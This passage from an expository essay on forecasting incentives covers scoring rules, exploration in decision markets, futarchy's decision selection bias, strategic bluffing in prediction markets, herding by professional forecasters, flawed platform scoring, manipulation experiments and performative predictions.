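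An adviser who receives an ordinary Brier score for the option taken has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, in every round with the safe option, however well she knows it. With the new option, her expected loss is 0.25 in the first round and 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148, in each later round, whether the trial succeeded or failed. She therefore wants the trial, and if it fails, she wants the principal to keep taking the new option even though it will probably keep failing.

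| Adviser's pay | First round | After a failed trial | Principal's expected successes in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in all ten rounds | New option | Safe option | 6.89 |
| Share in the first round only | Safe option | No trial takes place | 6.00 |
| Brier score for the option taken | New option | New option | 5.00 |

Dividing the Brier score for each option by the chance that the principal takes it would stop her from preferring a predictable failure within a round, but she would still care about what she learns for later rounds. Suppose two rounds remain and the principal takes the option with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time. If she honestly reports 0.6 for the other option and 0.5 for the new one, the new option has only a 5 per cent chance of being tried. If she reports about 0.55 for both, with the new option very slightly higher, its chance rises to 95 per cent.

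This misreport adds 0.005 to her expected loss. A trial would reduce her expected loss on the new option in the final round by 0.102, and the misreport makes a trial so much more likely that it reduces that loss by 0.092 on average. Like the epidemiologist who wanted a vaccine trial, she accepts a worse expected score on one forecast in exchange for information. The principal happens to benefit here too. But if the first trial failed, she would still learn something from a second, while he would do better to stop.

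### Exploration that fades but never ends

Over a long series of decisions, a principal would like to explore less and less. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked out how far the principal can reduce exploration when the agent forms its beliefs by running an internal market. The traders in this market are simple programs that bet on what each action would lead to. The agent usually takes the action with the best price and cancels the bets on the others.

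A trader can exploit the cancellations. If it bets heavily that a good action would turn out badly, the price falls and the agent avoids the action. The bet is then never settled, so the trader keeps its money and can repeat the bet at the next decision. The agent might avoid the good action forever, with no evidence that the action is bad.

Occasional exploration ruins the trader only if there is enough of it. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the trader loses only about one bet in total on average, which a rich enough trader can afford. A fixed 1 per cent chance of exploring at each step would eventually ruin the trader, but the agent would also keep wasting 1 per cent of its decisions.

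A chance of 1/n at step n avoids both problems. The chance shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of steps spent exploring, which is why this is called density-zero exploration. But the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, and so do the trader's losses. This growth is slow, with the agent exploring about 14 times on average in the first million steps, compared with 10,000 times at a constant 1 per cent.

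The trader can still win by choosing which steps to bet on. Suppose the most important decisions fall on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the trader bets against the good action only on those. The agent's chances of exploring there are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which again add up to 1. Garrabrant's full scheme therefore covers every set of steps that a reasonably fast program could pick out. It gives each set a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and makes the agent explore at the set's k-th step with a chance of at least the weight divided by k. The chances of exploring within each set then add up to infinity, while the overall chance of exploring at a given step still shrinks to zero as the steps go on.

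The scheme assumes that a bad choice does only temporary harm. If one action would permanently destroy everything of value, the agent should never take it, but an agent that explores forever almost certainly will. For example, if it takes that action with probability 1/n at each step n from the second onwards, its chance of having avoided disaster after N steps is 1/N, or one in a thousand after a thousand steps. Exploring more slowly only delays the disaster, unless the probabilities of taking the action at each step have a finite sum. In that case, a rich trader can again deter the agent from good actions.

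### Making hypotheses pay for their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option and promises a specific reward for taking it. It decides what to test based on which hypothesis promises the highest reward.

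Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates of its rewards must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent may reject it only if it repeatedly tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

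They show how to build one with an auction. Before each decision, every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward loses money and soon can't bid. So that it can bid again, the agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) to hypothesis number i in round n. The total handed out in a round shrinks towards zero, but the total each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit. Garrabrant's exploration chances strike the same balance.

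Suppose a safe option always yields 0.6, and one hypothesis recommends it and promises 0.6. Because that promise always holds, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, so its long-run average reward must be at least 0.6. Another hypothesis recommends a new option and promises 0.9, but the option actually yields 0.1. This hypothesis must bid more than 0.6 to win the auction, so it loses at least 0.5 on each test. If it is first on the list, its allowance over a million rounds totals about 14, enough for fewer than thirty tests. If the new option does yield 0.9, the hypothesis gets its money back every time and the agent keeps following it.

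An auction can choose the tests without any random draw, and Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomizing. In their example, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5 on this problem, and is empty if it chooses the box. Whatever the agent does, the other option would have given a higher reward, so it always falls short by a standard that compares its rewards with those of the options it passed up. An agent that counts only the rewards it gets learns to take the 0.5.

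This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, whose weights make honest forecasting the best strategy in a single decision. The inductive agent learns good behaviour only in the limit, and may do badly for a long time first. It also tries to maximise the reward from the present decision and ignores the effects on later ones. A hypothesis that predicts a high reward for an irreversible action could win an auction, and testing it once could ruin the agent.

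### Conditional prices and causal effects

Hanson's proposal to run one market per action and take the action with the best price became known as futarchy when he applied it to government. Citizens would vote on what they want, such as a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on which policies would achieve it. Critics object that such markets estimate what will happen if a policy is adopted, which can differ from what the policy causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave an early version of this argument in 2015, with an imaginary US presidential election in which futarchy leads to the wrong choice.

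In 2025 the blogger Dynomight revived the dispute in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. A bet that someone will survive, valid only if their vitamin D level is high, should therefore trade at a high price. But much of the difference arises because people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. Similarly, a market can predict a low price for Tesla's shares if the board dismisses Elon Musk, even if every trader thinks that dismissing him would help the company. The traders may believe that a board willing to dismiss him would also do other, more harmful things.

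Hanson had already listed this problem among the difficulties in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, where he called it "decision selection bias." He argues that it arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices lack. He suggests letting prices decide directly or letting insiders trade, and announcing the moment of decision clearly.

Dynomight replied that letting the market decide isn't enough. In the best-known example, coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The coin with the higher price at the close is flipped, its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and all bets on the other coin are refunded. Suppose traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the close. A contract on B then pays $1 if B always lands heads, and is refunded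 if B always lands tails, because A will be flipped instead. It is therefore worth buying at any price below $1, even though B is less likely than A to land heads given what traders know now.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market. Traders soon bid coin B up to about 90 per cent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article also describes a rock, paper, scissors match in which a market chose one side's moves and that side won four rounds to three. This is weak evidence for futarchy, since random moves would win half of such matches.

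The high price for coin B did no harm by itself, because the truth about B was due to come out before the market chose a coin. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price could do harm in a second version, where the market may close at any time. If the close and the news about B are equally likely to come first, a contract on B is worth 74 cents. B would therefore stay the favourite even if A landed heads 70 per cent of the time, and an early close would then mean flipping the worse coin.

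Hanson says that the bias occurs only when new information arrives after the price is set and before the decision is made. He would hold a separate market just before each time a decision could be made, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. A bet on flipping B today is then settled before any news arrives, and is worth 59 cents.

Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market cancels all bets below some price. Two traders might agree about everything that happens above that price but disagree about what the action would have led to below it. They expect the same payments, so they bid the same despite their different beliefs about the action's effect. The proof closely resembles the one that rules out strict honesty under a deterministic decision rule.

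Even if the prices of unlikely actions are unreliable, the best action may still have the highest price, though Dynomight's coin example shows that this fails when news can arrive after the bids. A commenter on Dynomight's post illustrates the idea with amputating a cancer patient's left leg, which would be the best treatment only if some rare scan results came back. A trader can safely bid up the amputation while it has no chance of winning, because she will get her money back unless the scans support it. If her own bid were about to cause the amputation, she would sell.

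Another objection is that traders can create the correlation themselves. Suppose a proposed bronze statue is useless and would lower national welfare by 2. Without it, welfare will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, which are equally likely. If traders expect approval 70 per cent of the time in good times and 30 per cent in bad times, approval is a sign of good times. Welfare then averages 86 given approval and 72 given rejection, so following the prices would mean building the statue. Hanson's answer applies here too, because approval tells traders nothing new if the final prices already reflect everything they know. But a real market measures prices over some period, and traders may still be learning from each other when it ends.

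### Whether randomising ruins the market

Vitamin trials establish causes by assigning people at random, and both sides agree that making decisions at random would remove the bias. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice before a decision and flipping a coin to decide if both showed one. Traders could then bet on what would happen in that case alone. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he prefers to reject at random about 5 per cent of the changes the market approves, because occasionally dropping a good idea does less harm than adopting a bad one. However, this method gives unbiased estimates only for leaving things as they are.

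Critics reply that randomising either changes too little or makes the market useless for decisions. If the government flips a coin for 5 per cent of its decisions and settles every bet as usual, the statue's apparent advantage falls only from 14 to 13.2. The statue would keep its lead until the government made more than 87.5 per cent of its decisions by coin flip, which would leave the market with little influence.

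The government could instead settle only the bets on decisions made by coin flip, and refund the rest. This removes the bias but makes manipulation cheap. Suppose 1 per cent of decisions are made by coin flip and the government otherwise follows the prices. A firm that would earn $1 million from a contract inflates the price of the option that gives it the contract. It then wins the contract in the 99 per cent of cases decided by price, and its bets can lose money only in the 0.5 per cent in which the coin flip also gives it the contract. It could lose up to $198 million in each of those cases and still break even on average. An honest trader who corrects a price that is wrong by ten cents can expect to earn only a twentieth of a cent, about what a dollar earns in five days at 4 per cent interest.

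These figures are correct for ordinary bets, but neither scheme divides the payments by the chance of the action. If the market for the two coins flips the favourite 95 per cent of the time and settles bets at face value, a contract on coin B is still worth 96 cents once traders expect to learn the truth. If it divides each gain and loss by the chance that B would be flipped, the fair price is 59 cents. A coin that always lands tails is flipped only one time in twenty, but the buyer then loses twenty times as much, which exactly offsets the times when it isn't flipped and she loses nothing.

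The same weights would give the statue's true effect, a loss of 2, even if the government followed the market 95 per cent of the time. So the government can get accurate prices and still act on them. The weights also make manipulation expensive again. In the scheme that settles only the coin-flip decisions, they multiply the firm's losses by 200 and cut the amount it could afford to stake from $198 million to about $1 million.

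Honest traders would also need enough money to cover losses of that size. One suggestion is to sell them claims that pay $1 only if the random draw selects the policy. At a chance of 0.5 per cent, such a claim should cost about half a cent, so a trader could back a $200 bet with $1. She could still lose that dollar, and if the draw selected a policy that the government expected to fail, the government would still have to carry it out.

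Weights don't help against someone who cares more about the decision than about the bet. Some cryptocurrency projects already let markets decide on proposals by comparing the price of the project's token if a proposal passes with its price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* sets out ways for a proposer to push the first price above the second without creating matching value for token holders. The defences it proposes rely on human reviewers, so a project that uses them can't leave its decisions entirely to the market.

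## Reports aimed at rivals, markets and audiences

A proposer who inflates a token's price wants to change a decision. A trader can also profit by distorting a price that no decision depends on, because other traders learn from the price and the trader who misled them can later trade against their mistakes. Contest entrants and professional forecasters may also choose their reports to influence what others believe, which economists call signalling.

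### Why a second trade changes the first

In a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the probability from r₀ to r receives S(r, y) − S(r₀, y). If she trades only once, she cannot influence r₀, so she does best by moving the probability to her true belief, as under any proper score. If she can trade again later, her first trade also affects what the next trader learns and the probability he leaves for her.

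Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a private bit that is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other's bit. In a prediction market on whether the two bits match, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. The market uses the logarithmic score multiplied by b dollars and opens at 0.5002, the chance of a match before anyone looks at a bit.

If Alice's bit is 1, she thinks the chance of a match is 0.51, and if it is 0, she thinks it is 0.49. Moving the market to her belief earns her 0.0002b on average, or 20 cents if b is $1,000. But the move reveals her bit to Bob. He compares it with his own and moves the price to 1 or 0, which earns him 0.693b on average, or $693, and leaves Alice nothing to correct on her second turn.

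If Alice stays silent on her first turn, Bob moves the price to 0.51 or 0.49. He trades only once, so he has no reason to mislead her. She works out his bit from the price and makes the $693 herself. Her silence is an information trade in which she gives up 20 cents to see Bob's bit.

The example depends on the slight bias in the bits. If they were fair, knowing only one would not help predict whether they match. Bob would leave the price at 0.5, and Alice would learn nothing by waiting.

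Alice might do even better by lying. If her bit is 1 and she moves the price to 0.49 instead of 0.51, she expects to make only 0.0008b less on that trade. If Bob believed her, he would conclude that her bit was 0 and become certain of the wrong answer. Alice could then correct the price for an unlimited profit, because the logarithmic score has no lower bound. Bob can work this out, so he has reason not to trust her.

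### Information that overlaps and information that combines

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) worked out when traders will still trade honestly if they get a second turn. In their model, traders don't know what the others have seen, but they know how everyone's private evidence relates to the outcome. The results depend on how the pieces of evidence relate to each other.

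In one example, a market predicts whether a factory made a batch of goods from good or poor materials. An item breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials were good and 0.1 if they were poor. Each customer knows only whether her own item broke. The customers' evidence is independent given the outcome, because once the quality of the materials is fixed, whether one item breaks doesn't affect the chance that another does. When evidence is independent in this way, trading honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by changing her behaviour while the others keep to theirs. It is the only equilibrium if each possible observation would lead a trader to a different belief.

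Alice's and Bob's bits are independent before anyone knows the outcome. Once somebody announces that the bits match, anyone who knows one bit also knows the other. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium with this kind of evidence if any trader has more than one turn.

Alice and Bob together move the price from its opening value to one that reflects their combined knowledge, and their total expected profit from doing so is fixed. Alice therefore wants to leave Bob as little of that profit as possible. If their evidence overlaps, she does this by revealing hers, because he can then profit only from what his evidence adds. If their evidence is independent beforehand, revealing hers would make his more valuable, so she stays silent.

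The table compares Alice's average profit in three markets. In the third, she and Bob have each researched a project, and either person's research alone would move a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

| What the market predicts | Alice reveals her evidence at once | Alice waits for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two bits match | 0.0002b | 0.693b |
| Whether two fair coins both land heads | 0.216b | 0.347b |
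| Whether a project succeeds | 0.193b | 0.126b |

Economists call pieces of evidence substitutes when they overlap and complements when they are worth more together. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains the difference by noting that whoever bets second after an honest bet effectively sees both pieces. A bettor therefore does better to wait if the pieces are complements, but to bet early if they are substitutes, before someone else makes their own piece redundant.

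Waiting is also risky when several traders know the same thing. If a third trader had seen Alice's bit, he could profit from Bob's move before she did. Such traders race to use their information, which makes waiting less of a problem in a busy market than in one that relies on a few specialists.

### Betting against one's own information

In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues give an example in which lying is part of an equilibrium. Alice and Bob each see one coin, and the market predicts whether both landed heads. With fair coins, it opens at 0.25. If Alice sees tails, she knows the event can't happen, and she would earn 0.288b for certain by moving the price to 0.

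She could instead pretend to have heads and move the price to 0.5, which loses her 0.405b. If Bob has tails, he moves the price to 0 and she gains nothing more. If Bob has heads and trusts her, he moves the price to 1 and she makes an unlimited profit by moving it to 0.

In equilibrium, Alice pretends to have heads one time in three when she has tails. When Bob has heads and sees the price at 0.5, he raises it only to 0.75, because he allows for the chance that she is lying. Alice then earns 1.386b by returning the price to 0. This happens half the time, and her average profit from lying is also 0.288b, so she has no reason to lie more often or less often.

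This analysis allows Alice only two strategies, honesty and pretending to have heads. If she could also stay silent, she would earn 0.347b on average instead of 0.288b. Gao, Zhang and Chen later studied a broader class of markets in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*. They assume that the traders' evidence is independent before the outcome is known, that every piece of it matters, and that others can always infer it from an honest trade. They prove that an equilibrium exists and that in every equilibrium Alice reveals nothing on her first turn.

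With more traders, each wants to trade after all the others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take turns repeatedly, and their last turns come in that order. Ben reveals nothing until Ann has had her last turn, and Cara reveals nothing until Ben has had his. Ann has no reason to hurry either, so the price may not move until shortly before the market closes. A company that wants an early warning from its employees could run such a market for months and learn nothing until the final day.

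Traders' evidence in real markets is often partly overlapping and partly complementary. Gao and colleagues study a three-turn market in which Alice has two possible observations. They show that in any equilibrium she reports honestly, waits, or mixes honest reporting with a less informative report, but they don't prove that an equilibrium always exists. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) studies the same market and treats Alice's first trade as an attempt to persuade Bob.

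Theorists assume that traders calculate a lot, but there is some experimental support for their predictions. Lian Jian and Rahul Sami tested market scoring rules in a laboratory with both kinds of evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, the results confirmed the earlier predictions when participants knew the trading order in advance.

One remedy is to shrink the gains and losses from later trades. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that, with two traders whose evidence is independent beforehand, this makes the price converge exponentially to the fully informed price in any equilibrium. But it doesn't make every trader honest immediately. In the example with the two bits, Alice would still wait unless the market cut her second-turn profit by more than 99.9 per cent. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) design markets in which traders are always honest,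 but the sponsor's worst-case loss is larger.

Other market designs have related problems. In a dynamic parimutuel market, people who bet on the right outcome share the money that everyone staked. If the market opens at a price of 0.5 and Alice expects a perfectly informed trader to arrive later, she does best by moving the price to the square of her belief. With a belief of 0.8 she moves it only to 0.64, and with a belief of 0.7 she doesn't trade at all. She holds back because the later trader will buy so many winning shares that hers will be worth little more than the minimum.

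### When only the best score wins

A single prize can distort forecasts even when forecasters can't learn from each other. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. The one with the best Brier score wins a prize, and forecasters who tie for best split it. Nine of them report 0.7. If the tenth does the same, she gets a tenth of the prize whatever happens. If she reports 1, she has a 0.7 chance of winning the whole prize, because she wins if the event happens.

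Reporting 1 lowers her expected Brier score by 0.09, but the score matters to her only if it changes her rank. Reporting 0.71 would give her the same chance of winning and lower her expected score by only 0.0001. Even reporting 0.69 would be better for her than reporting honestly, because she would win whenever the event didn't happen.

Her rivals can reason in the same way. In one stable outcome, seven of the ten report 1 and three report 0. Each then expects a tenth of the prize and would expect less after switching sides or moving to the middle. The average of the reports is still 0.7, but each report is far from what its author believes.

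Adding questions reduces the problem, because luck matters less and exaggeration is more likely to be penalised. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions, 31 entrants and prizes for the top three. An entrant who knew the true probability distribution for every answer and reported it honestly won a prize 13.5 per cent of the time, not much more than the 9.7 per cent expected if all entrants were equally skilled. Changing both the centre and the spread of one forecast raised her chance to 16.2 per cent, and changing the spread of two raised it to 17.3 per cent. Most of the incentive to distort a single forecast disappeared once there were about ten questions.

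### Forecasting for a reputation

Most professional forecasters have no explicit score. Their employers and clients try to judge how good their information is from their forecasts and the outcomes. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, survey this reputational forecasting alongside scoring rules and contests.

Suppose everyone thinks a company has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its profit target. An analyst sees private evidence that points to "meet" or "miss". If she is talented, the evidence is right 90 per cent of the time; otherwise it is right half the time. Neither she nor her clients know whether she is talented, and they all think there is a 50 per cent chance that she is.

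If her evidence points to a miss, she should still think the company has a 0.63 chance of meeting the target, because the public information is stronger than her own. Suppose she has to name one outcome, and her clients assume it is the one her evidence pointed to. They raise their probability that she is talented to 0.64 if her forecast is right and lower it to 0.17 if it is wrong. Her expected reputation is therefore 0.34 if she names "miss" and 0.47 if she names "meet". She herds, naming "meet" whatever she has seen, so her forecast adds nothing to the consensus.

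In this example she herds only if the public probability of either outcome is above 0.7, the average accuracy of her evidence. When the public probability is closer to even, she does better by naming the outcome her evidence favours.

Herding can also affect numerical forecasts. Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2 per cent, the analyst's own data suggest 4 per cent, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3 per cent, and clients who expect honesty can infer from it that her data suggested 4. But she expects growth of 3 per cent, so she would like them to think that her data suggested 3. She can do this by forecasting 2.5 per cent.

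Once clients expect this shading, they will correct for it, and she will want to shade further. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found that forecasters who want to look well informed can't credibly communicate everything they know. In equilibrium their forecasts are imprecise, such as "above average", but they don't systematically mislead clients who understand the incentives.

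The same paper found that a contest with a single prize has the opposite effect, pushing forecasts too far from the consensus. Concern for reputation can also lead a forecaster to exaggerate, if she knows how good her information is and her clients don't. Talented forecasters have more reason to depart from the consensus, so an untalented one may make a bold forecast to resemble them. This is most tempting when clients will judge her before they know the outcome, or when they remember one spectacular success and forget several failures.

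Studies of real forecasters have found both herding and exaggeration. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when their accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Owen Lamont, 2002) found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established.

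*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999), compared economists in different industries. Those at independent forecasting firms, who gain the most from publicity, made the forecasts furthest from the consensus. This fits the contest model, since a newspaper is more likely to write about the one economist who predicted a recession than about forty who narrowly missed it.

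Similar forecasts don't by themselves prove herding, because forecasters read the same news. *Who Herds?* (2006), by Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati, used a better test. If analysts honestly report the middle of the range they consider likely, earnings should exceed the forecast about half the time, whether the forecast is above or below the consensus. The paper found that forecasts above the consensus were usually too high and forecasts below it were usually too low. So these analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, although Hong and colleagues had found that the least experienced analysts differed from it less than others did.

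Overshooting could also be an honest mistake by analysts who trust their own information too much. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann, 1996) tested whether interest-rate forecasters were imitating the habits of their most accurate colleagues. It found that forecasts were biased towards the habits of the least accurate forecasters, which fits errors of judgment better than a strategy for looking talented.

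### What forecasting platforms reward

Sempere and Lawsen examined public forecasting platforms in 2021. The most serious problem they found was in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open and other sites that used the same software. These sites averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the time a question was open. If the question closed early, the average covered only that shorter period, so early forecasts counted for much more.

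Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise can't happen, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, the question closes and r determines her whole score. If it doesn't, r determines only two weeks out of 52. Her expected loss is

0.1·(1 − r)² + 0.9·(2/52)·r²

which is smallest when r is 0.74. She should therefore report 74 per cent when she believes 10 per cent. If the event could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the same reasoning would turn a belief of 1 per cent into a report of 88 per cent.

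The remedy is to average over the question's planned length even if it closes early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other teams voted to keep the rule. The company's private platform for its best forecasters used a proper score.

The flaw could also have affected what researchers learned from that tournament. The winning team moved its average forecasts closer to 0 or 1 and found that this improved its score. Sempere and Lawsen show that the rule sometimes rewards such adjustments even when the original forecasts are correct. They estimate the possible advantage at 10 to 20 per cent, which is too small to explain the team's victory, because it led the other research teams by 35 to 72 per cent.

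Platforms can also distort forecasters' effort even when the score is proper for each question. If a platform ranks people by their average Brier loss, a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly, because answering would raise her average. If points add up across questions, forecasters gain by answering everything, and copying the community's forecast is an easy way to do so. Lawsen and Sempere thought copying could take a new user into Metaculus's top 100 within a few months. Copied forecasts then slow the community's response to news, because the people who made them seldom update them.

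Ranking also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. One of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus users commented on 60 per cent of the questions they forecast, but the others commented on between 0.7 and 21 per cent. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about cutting back on comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. The organisers of one tournament with a $50,000 prize had to require at least three comments from each participant.

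Metaculus introduced new scores in late 2023. One compares a forecaster with chance, and another, the peer score, compares her with other forecasters. Its tournaments began to divide prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, instead of reserving it for the top few places. A small improvement now earns more money for anyone with a positive total, but squaring still rewards risk. An entrant with an even chance of totaling 0 or 20 wins, on average, twice as much as she would with a certain 10, if the other entrants' totals stay the same. Forecasters also still have a reason to withhold useful information, because helping a rival lowers their own peer score.

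### Paying to move a price

Some traders care more about the price than about their winnings. Politicians have bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger, and a company might want a market to predict success for its product. As with any outside stake, how far such a trader will distort the price depends on what she gains from doing so and what she loses on her bets.

In a logarithmic market with b set to $1,000, suppose the price is 0.5 and everyone knows this is the correct probability. A manipulator who pushes the price to 0.6 loses $20 on average. The next trader can push it back and expect to make $20. The manipulator therefore pays other traders to correct the price, and the prospect of such profits may attract people who would otherwise ignore the market.

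Traders correct a manipulated price only if some of them are confident that it is wrong. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) models a trader's belief after seeing the price as a weighted average of the price and her earlier opinion. If she gives all the weight to the price, she will never correct it. Traders with strong opinions don't fully correct it either, because they dislike risk and have limited money. In a simulation with eleven traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs, the market reversed only about 40 per cent of a five-point push to the price.

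Earlier field evidence suggested that distortions vanish quickly. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer reported that he had placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about twelve minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about twenty minutes. But cancelling the bets removed his money from the pool, and people who bet on races every week may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election, too few to detect small effects that last for months.

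Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. Each push cost no more than 200 units of Manifold's play currency, which users could at the time convert into a $2 donation to charity. The average price gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down started at 10 points and was 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty.

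Other traders reversed a quarter of the distortion in the first week but less than half of it in two months, even though automated programs that look for mispriced bets did much of the trading on Manifold.

Some markets recovered faster than others. Where Metaculus had the same question, traders reversed 47 per cent of the push within a week, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. They reversed 33 per cent in markets with more traders than the median and 17 per cent in the rest. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, and the evidence for each difference is fairly weak. But the pattern fits their model, in which the people who correct a price have some other basis for their opinion.

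They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. This time they pushed prices by four points, at an average cost of about $16. The distortion seemed to fade faster, perhaps because these markets were more active, but prices in the two groups still differed at the end of the week.

Larger markets might be harder to manipulate, because more people are watching and it costs more to move the price. But Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a price change of a given size could also last longer there, since reversing it would require more money and other traders might mistake an expensive bet for a sign of inside knowledge. They also point out that they made only one bet per market, while a determined manipulator could keep betting. A very large price change, however, might look too suspicious for anyone to believe.

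Inventing evidence can be a cheaper way to move a market price than buying shares. In July 2017 an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the singer Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. Sempere and Lawsen recount that the price of a share in her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, before closing at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at 63 cents and sold at 70 for a profit of 11 per cent before fees. The political scientist Michael McDonald, who investigated the poll, thought its creators mainly wanted attention.

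Some traders try to change the outcome itself, as *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes for short-term bitcoin bets on the site Polymarket.

How much a lasting distortion matters depends on who uses the price. If a market's original price was right and a push has left it three percentage points off after two months, the expected Brier loss is only 0.0009 higher. Someone checking the market's accuracy would hardly notice. But if an agency acts whenever the price reaches 0.5, the same distortion would make it act on an event whose true probability is 0.47.

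## Scores that are harder to manipulate

A forecaster can manipulate its score by changing the event itself, as when an analyst's gloomy forecast frightens a bank's depositors into withdrawing their money. It can also change the evaluation label, the record of what happened that determines the score, as when a contractor's persuasive report sways the person judging the finished work. A perfect record of events would prevent only the second kind of manipulation.

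### Forecasts that change their own event

McCarthy's 1956 paper assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as Boeken and colleagues point out. Suppose instead that a newspaper publishes an analyst's report r of the chance of a bank run, and that readers' reactions make the true chance

0.2 + 0.4r

If the analyst reports 1/3, the chance of a run is exactly 1/3, so her report is self-consistent. Her expected Brier loss is then 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. If she reports 0, the chance of a run falls to 0.2 and her expected loss falls to 0.200. Her expected loss from reporting r is 0.2 + 0.2r², so she minimizes it by reporting 0, even though she knows that report is wrong.

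The misreport adds (0 − 0.2)², or 0.04, to her expected loss, but it also lowers the unpredictability term, p(1 − p), from 0.222 to 0.160. Here the misreport calms the depositors, but it could also alarm them. If publication made the chance of a run 0.4 + 0.4r, the self-consistent report would be 2/3. By the same arithmetic, she would then report 1 and raise the chance of a run to 0.8.

Switching to another proper score doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper score fails for some pattern of influence, even when exactly one report is self-consistent. Write f(r) for the chance that a report r brings about. The analyst's expected score is the height at f(r) of the line that touches G at r, which is G(r) + G′(r)·(f(r) − r). If her best report lies strictly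 between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, so

r − f(r) = f′(r)·G′(r)/G″(r)

Her best report is therefore accurate only if a small change in it would have no influence, or if G is flat at that point. Under the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(r)·(r − ½), so her error is at most her influence multiplied by the distance of her report from one half. With an influence of 0.4, the error can be as large as 0.2, which is the error of the analyst who reports 0.

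For yes-or-no events, the principal can shrink the error by choosing a score for which G′ is always small compared with G″. If G′(r) is e^(40r), G′/G″ is 1/40 everywhere, and the analyst reports 0.35 when the true chance is 0.34. But a small misreport near 2/3 then lowers her expected score by almost 800 times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a guarantee penalizes misreports this unevenly. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error as small as the principal likes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of scores that deters manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

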